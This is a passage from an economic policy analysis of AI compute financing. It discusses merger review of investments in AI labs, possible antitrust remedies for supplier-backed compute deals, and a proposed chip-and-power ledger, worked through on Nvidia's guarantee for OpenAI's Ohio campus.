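These authorities decided only that they could not review the partnership as a merger, not that it was harmless. A CMA official warned that the Microsoft decision was not "a clean bill of health". The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, too long ago to review. It could therefore act only if that influence had since grown into control, and OpenAI's greater freedom to buy computing elsewhere was evidence against control.

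The Amazon decision might not come out the same way today. The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million limit at the time. The limit rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's worldwide sales now run at $68 billion a year. Since January 2025, the CMA can also review some deals based on one company's size and market share, if the other company has a link to the UK. A large new investment could therefore raise the question of material influence again, though Amazon's lack of votes would still count in its favour.

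European authorities have been more willing than American ones to treat a combination of hiring and licensing as a merger. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review, and cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The Commission also considered it a merger, but dropped the case after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The Next Web suggests that a deal like Groq's may escape European review because neither licensing nor hiring is a merger on its own. The Inflection decisions suggest that the larger obstacle to review is the target's small sales in Europe.

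### Which remedies would help?

#### Notice of compute-for-equity deals

Authorities could require notice whenever a supplier gives a large customer more than, say, $1 billion in investment or guarantees, or grants it a warrant of similar value. The cost should be modest. The International Monetary Fund's review covered only 14 circular financing deals since 2023, whereas companies notified 2,555 US transactions in the year to September 2026, by Robinson's preliminary count. Such a narrow rule would also answer much of the Texas court's objection, because companies in unrelated industries would pay nothing.

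The FTC wrote the rule that exempts warrants until their holders exercise them, so it could probably change it. Congress would probably have to change the law to cover non-voting shares and guarantees, because the HSR Act covers acquisitions of voting securities and assets. When a company has already broken the law, the government can also ask a court to restrict its investments. In its search monopoly case against Google, the Justice Department first wanted the company to sell its stake in Anthropic, but in March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked for advance notice of future AI investments instead.

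#### Limits on exclusivity

Nvidia can argue that it received exclusivity in Ohio in return for taking a risk no bank would take. That justifies exclusivity while the risk lasts, but the guarantee could end long before the exclusivity, which lasts at least 20 years. An authority could let exclusivity run only as long as the guarantee. A cap on the share of a lab's total computing that one supplier may reserve would target the harm more directly, but it would need regular revision because labs' needs change quickly.

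These limits should apply only to a dominant supplier. If they also covered AMD, they could stop it from offering enough to persuade a customer to leave Nvidia.

#### Information barriers

Competition authorities could require a supplier to keep a lab's confidential information away from staff who build competing products or negotiate prices. The FTC has used this remedy in the chip industry. When Broadcom bought the network equipment maker Brocade in 2017, the FTC required it to keep the staff who handled Cisco's confidential information separate, because Cisco was both Broadcom's customer and Brocade's rival.

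Information barriers are less convincing at the top of a company, where the same executives may approve investments, product plans and chip supply. A supplier might also invest less if a barrier stopped it from using what it learned about a lab to judge the lab's prospects. A workable barrier would let the investment team see the lab's finances and research but keep rivals' chip prices from the sales team.

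#### Equal treatment in supply

An authority could also require a chipmaker to supply companies on fair terms whether or not it owns shares in them. China imposed such a condition when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020. In September 2025 its market regulator said after a preliminary investigation that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of that approval. The case is a poor guide to how the remedy would work elsewhere, because US export controls restricted what Nvidia could sell in China and the two governments were in a trade dispute.

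During a shortage, equal treatment is hard to define. Serving customers in the order they applied would favour those with the money to order years ahead, and sharing chips in proportion to orders would encourage customers to order more than they need. A simpler first step would be to make the supplier record when each customer ordered, when it received its chips and why anyone moved up the queue. Authorities could then compare waiting times for companies in which the supplier owns shares with those for similar companies in which it owns none.

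## Could counting chips and power check the financial claims?

Counting chips and power could check some of the financial claims. It would show whether the capacity behind a sale exists, who owns it and who uses it, but not whether the users can keep paying for it.

Compute accounting means recording computing capacity in physical units alongside the financial figures. For each site, the record would list the chips, the power capacity in gigawatts, the owner, the operator, the user and the date the capacity came into use. It would also list chip-hours, the number of chips a customer rented multiplied by the hours rented. An auditor could then divide a cloud company's invoiced total by its chip-hours and check whether the price per chip-hour was reasonable.

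Even rough public figures on chips and power can raise questions about a reported payment. Matsuoka puts Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI and SpaceX, at roughly 300 megawatts and more than 200,000 chips. That is at least 146 million chip-hours a month, so Anthropic's monthly payment of $1.25 billion comes to at most $8.60 per chip-hour. By Matsuoka's own cost formula, a newer Nvidia chip bought at 2026 prices costs about $2.80 an hour to own and run. Anthropic may be paying a steep premium for capacity it could use at once, or the payment may cover more than this one site; an invoice listing chip-hours would show which.

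### One campus in four announcements

The same gigawatt of computing can appear in the announcements of a chipmaker, a landlord, a cloud company and a lab, because each has a contract for it. At the Ohio campus that Nvidia has guaranteed, OpenAI rents directly from the landlord without a cloud company, but a government department also made an announcement.

On 17 August 2026 Nvidia said it had secured an initial 4.25 gigawatts at SB Energy's Ohio campus. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced about 8 gigawatts there. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SB Energy lists 8,024 megawatts under contract. In March the US Department of Energy had announced a 10-gigawatt data centre on the site, as Newsday reported. Adding the four figures would give about 30 gigawatts for a campus planned for 8.

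The 8-gigawatt and 10-gigawatt figures both describe the whole campus. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, which they expect to support 8 gigawatts of IT load. The rest presumably goes to cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. The 10-gigawatt figure also appears in SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help with federal permits.

Announcements by the same two companies can also overlap. NVIDIA (2025) announced at least 10 gigawatts with OpenAI, OpenAI announced 5 more in February 2026, and the Ohio campus added 8 in August, for a total of 23. But Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, or 16 if it extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. At least 7 of the 23 gigawatts therefore repeat an earlier announcement or belong to a plan that lapsed.

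### A ledger for Ohio

A ledger avoids this by entering each block of capacity once, however many companies have a contract for it.

| | Block that Nvidia guarantees | Rest of the campus |
|---|---|---|
| IT load under contract | 4.25 gigawatts | 3.77 gigawatts |
| Owner of the buildings | SB Energy | SB Energy |
| Owner of the chips | Not announced | Not announced |
| User | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Nvidia chips per generation | About 1.5 million | Not published |
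| Due to open | 2028 to 2030 | By 2032 |
| Supplier's backing | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia has an option to provide it |
| In use in late November 2026 | None | None |

The campus therefore counts as 8.02 gigawatts under contract and zero in use. The table has no row for the operator because Nvidia's two descriptions conflict. Nvidia wrote in its press release that SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, but in its blog post that OpenAI will "build and operate" the AI factory. Most likely SB Energy will run the buildings and OpenAI the machines inside them, so a full ledger would need an entry for each company.

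Cape Fear Advisors report that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land and no foundations. Nobody had yet financed the gas plants that are supposed to supply most of the power. SB Energy had no data centres in operation when it filed to sell shares, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

The local government may end up with the best public record of what gets built. Under terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November, the project would pay local bodies about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, up to 17 buildings. If the contracted load were spread evenly across all 17, each would hold about 470 megawatts. The federal permitting dashboard lists two buildings, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). Together they would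 hold about 940 megawatts, reasonably close to the 800 megawatts that OpenAI expects first, in 2028.

### Dollars per gigawatt

In its post about Ohio, Nvidia says the initial deployment should provide 4.25 gigawatts. It then says each generation of its systems at the campus could represent about 1.5 million GPUs, or $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. Nvidia doesn't explicitly say whether these estimates are for the 4.25 gigawatts or all 8, but the GPU and revenue estimates fit only the smaller figure.

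The price per gigawatt is one reason to think so. The revenue comes to $35–47 billion per gigawatt over 4.25 gigawatts, but would be only $19–25 billion over 8 gigawatts. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress put the company's revenue per gigawatt at about $25 billion for Blackwell chips and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin systems.

The power per chip also fits. Matsuoka assumes that a Rubin chip draws 1.8 kilowatts, so 1.5 million of them would draw 2.7 gigawatts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity. The total would therefore be about 5.4 gigawatts. The campus plans 10 gigawatts of generation for 8 gigawatts of IT load, and at that ratio its first 4.25 gigawatts of IT load would need 5.3 gigawatts of generation. The closeness of the match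 is partly coincidence, because the campus will open with later chips that will probably draw more power each.

These are three different ways to count gigawatts, and the same sale gives a different price under each.

| What the gigawatts measure | Gigawatts | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 2.7 | $56 billion to $74 billion |
| IT load | 4.25 | $35 billion to $47 billion |
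| Generation for the site | 5.3 | $28 billion to $38 billion |

An analyst who took the dollars from a chipmaker and the gigawatts from a power company could be wrong by a factor of two.

It is harder to tell how much capacity Nvidia's estimate of $600 billion of sales to OpenAI through 2030 covers. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, divides the estimate by 16 and by 12 gigawatts and gets $37.5 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt, respectively. Vera Rubin's $40 billion per gigawatt is closer to the 16-gigawatt result, which would mean that the estimate includes capacity Nvidia has not yet agreed to support. But OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to last until 2032, so some of the 16 gigawatts should open after 2030, which favours the 12-gigawatt reading.

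Burke also estimates the cost of the land, power and buildings by subtracting Nvidia's revenue from Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion for a complete gigawatt. This gives $42 billion to $85 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, well below the $105 billion cap on Nvidia's guarantee. The guarantee also covers power procurement and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, and 20 years of rent has to cover a landlord's interest and profit as well as construction. These additional costs probably explain the gap, but confirming that would require the schedule of guaranteed values, which Nvidia withheld.

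### Testing sales against gigawatts

Nvidia does not publish how much of its sales outside the hyperscalers goes to neoclouds, but gigawatts can also help outsiders estimate it. In August, Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts installed at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. At Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 gigawatts would represent $125 billion of Nvidia products.

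Nvidia sold about $120 billion to data-centre customers other than hyperscalers in the nine months to October. If sales this quarter only match last quarter's, the year's total will be about $167 billion, and neoclouds will account for three quarters of it. This is a rough estimate, because chips shipped in one year may not start work until the next, and the 8 gigawatts may not measure IT load. Still, it suggests that most of the growth Nvidia presents as broad demand comes from neoclouds, and much less from industrial companies and governments.

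Nvidia's reported sales can also be checked against new data-centre capacity. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the October quarter. If a fifth of that came from Vera Rubin, as it had forecast, the systems it shipped would need data centres with about 4 gigawatts of power. If new data centres opened much more slowly than that for several quarters, chips that Nvidia had reported as sold would be piling up in storage. Kress said in August that every cloud was fully using its Nvidia compute, but that presumably covers only installed chips.

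On the same call, Nvidia forecast that labs it supports with its own balance sheet will provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. Regulators could check this directly against a ledger. With the 70% growth Nvidia forecasts, that share would be about $180 billion, or some 4.5 gigawatts at Vera Rubin's price per gigawatt. Hardly any of that capacity can be in Ohio, where the first buildings are due in 2028, so regulators could ask Nvidia which sites will hold it.

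### Who already counts chips

Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimates. In January 2026 it put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

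OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so they barely appear in figures that count chips by owner. The explorer estimates capacity by user instead. Adding the two datasets together would count the same chips twice.

These estimates are only partly independent of the financial claims they might be used to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* relies on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press coverage. Epoch AI estimates each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's chips partly from the hyperscalers' capital spending. If Nvidia's reported revenue were wrong, an estimate derived from it would be wrong in the same direction. For xAI, Epoch AI uses its own data on operating data centres, which is a better check because the data describe physical buildings.

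None of these datasets records who paid for the chips. The map of AI companies by Cen and colleagues includes investments and can trace money that returns to the company where it began, but it does not measure capacity. Its document view lists the same relationship once for every article that mentions it, so the entries can't be added up.

### Rules that count compute

Governments have written their own thresholds, mostly to find risky models or foreign misuse.

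| Rule | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train one model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | In force; fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU energy-efficiency reporting | Power and energy use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT load | Yearly reports since 2024 |
| US reporting of large clusters | Clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second | Proposed in September 2024; President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
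| US checks on cloud customers | Identity of foreign customers, and their training of certain large models | Proposed in January 2024; not adopted |

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the computation used to train a model, which is a poor guide to a lab's total computing capacity. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a lab achieves a third of that rate, it would reach the threshold in about five weeks with 10,000 H100s and in three and a half days with 100,000. It would send the European Commission the same kind of notice in both cases.

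The EU's energy reports come closer to a ledger because they cover each data centre's size, owner and operator. But they do not cover the tenant's chips or contracts, and the EU publishes only totals.

The US proposal on cloud customers came closest to covering financing. It would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's means and source of payment, but a bank account number does not show whose investment funded the account. The rule would not have covered American labs. Financing was irrelevant to the purpose of all four rules, because a model's safety does not depend on whether its developer paid for the chips from its own earnings.

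### What a count would miss

Different kinds of chips are hard to add into one total. Epoch AI converts them to H100s by the number of operations they can do each second. By that measure Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100, although it moves data from memory 43% faster, and Matsuoka argues that memory speed limits how fast a chip can produce text. Epoch AI acknowledges that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU. In 2025 it named a planned rack NVL144, counting each piece of silicon, and later called it NVL72, counting each package of two.

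How heavily chips are used varies even more than the hardware. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of producing a million tokens of text on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy the chips were. A ledger would therefore need separate entries for chips installed, hours rented and hours spent working. Rented hours can also mislead, because if a neocloud cannot find a customer and Nvidia takes the capacity under a backstop, the chips still count as rented. Naming the user in the ledger would show that Nvidia had taken them.

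Companies and governments would object that a list of the largest sites and what runs on them would help spies and saboteurs. The objection is weak for the location of a campus like the one in Ohio, which satellites can photograph and county officials discuss in public, but stronger for the number of chips in each building and what they are used for. A regulator could keep those details confidential and publish totals, as with the private reports on labs' commitments discussed earlier.

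The most serious limit is that a data centre can be fully used without much paying demand. Suppose a lab uses 60% of one's hours to train its next model, 25% to serve people who pay nothing and 15% to serve paying customers. The ledger would show the data centre in full use, but only 15% of its hours would bring in money from users.

Recording the source of each payment would help only partly. If a lab has raised $30 billion from its supplier and earned $50 billion from its users, it pays for compute from an account that holds both. No record of chips can show which dollars paid for a particular hour of compute.
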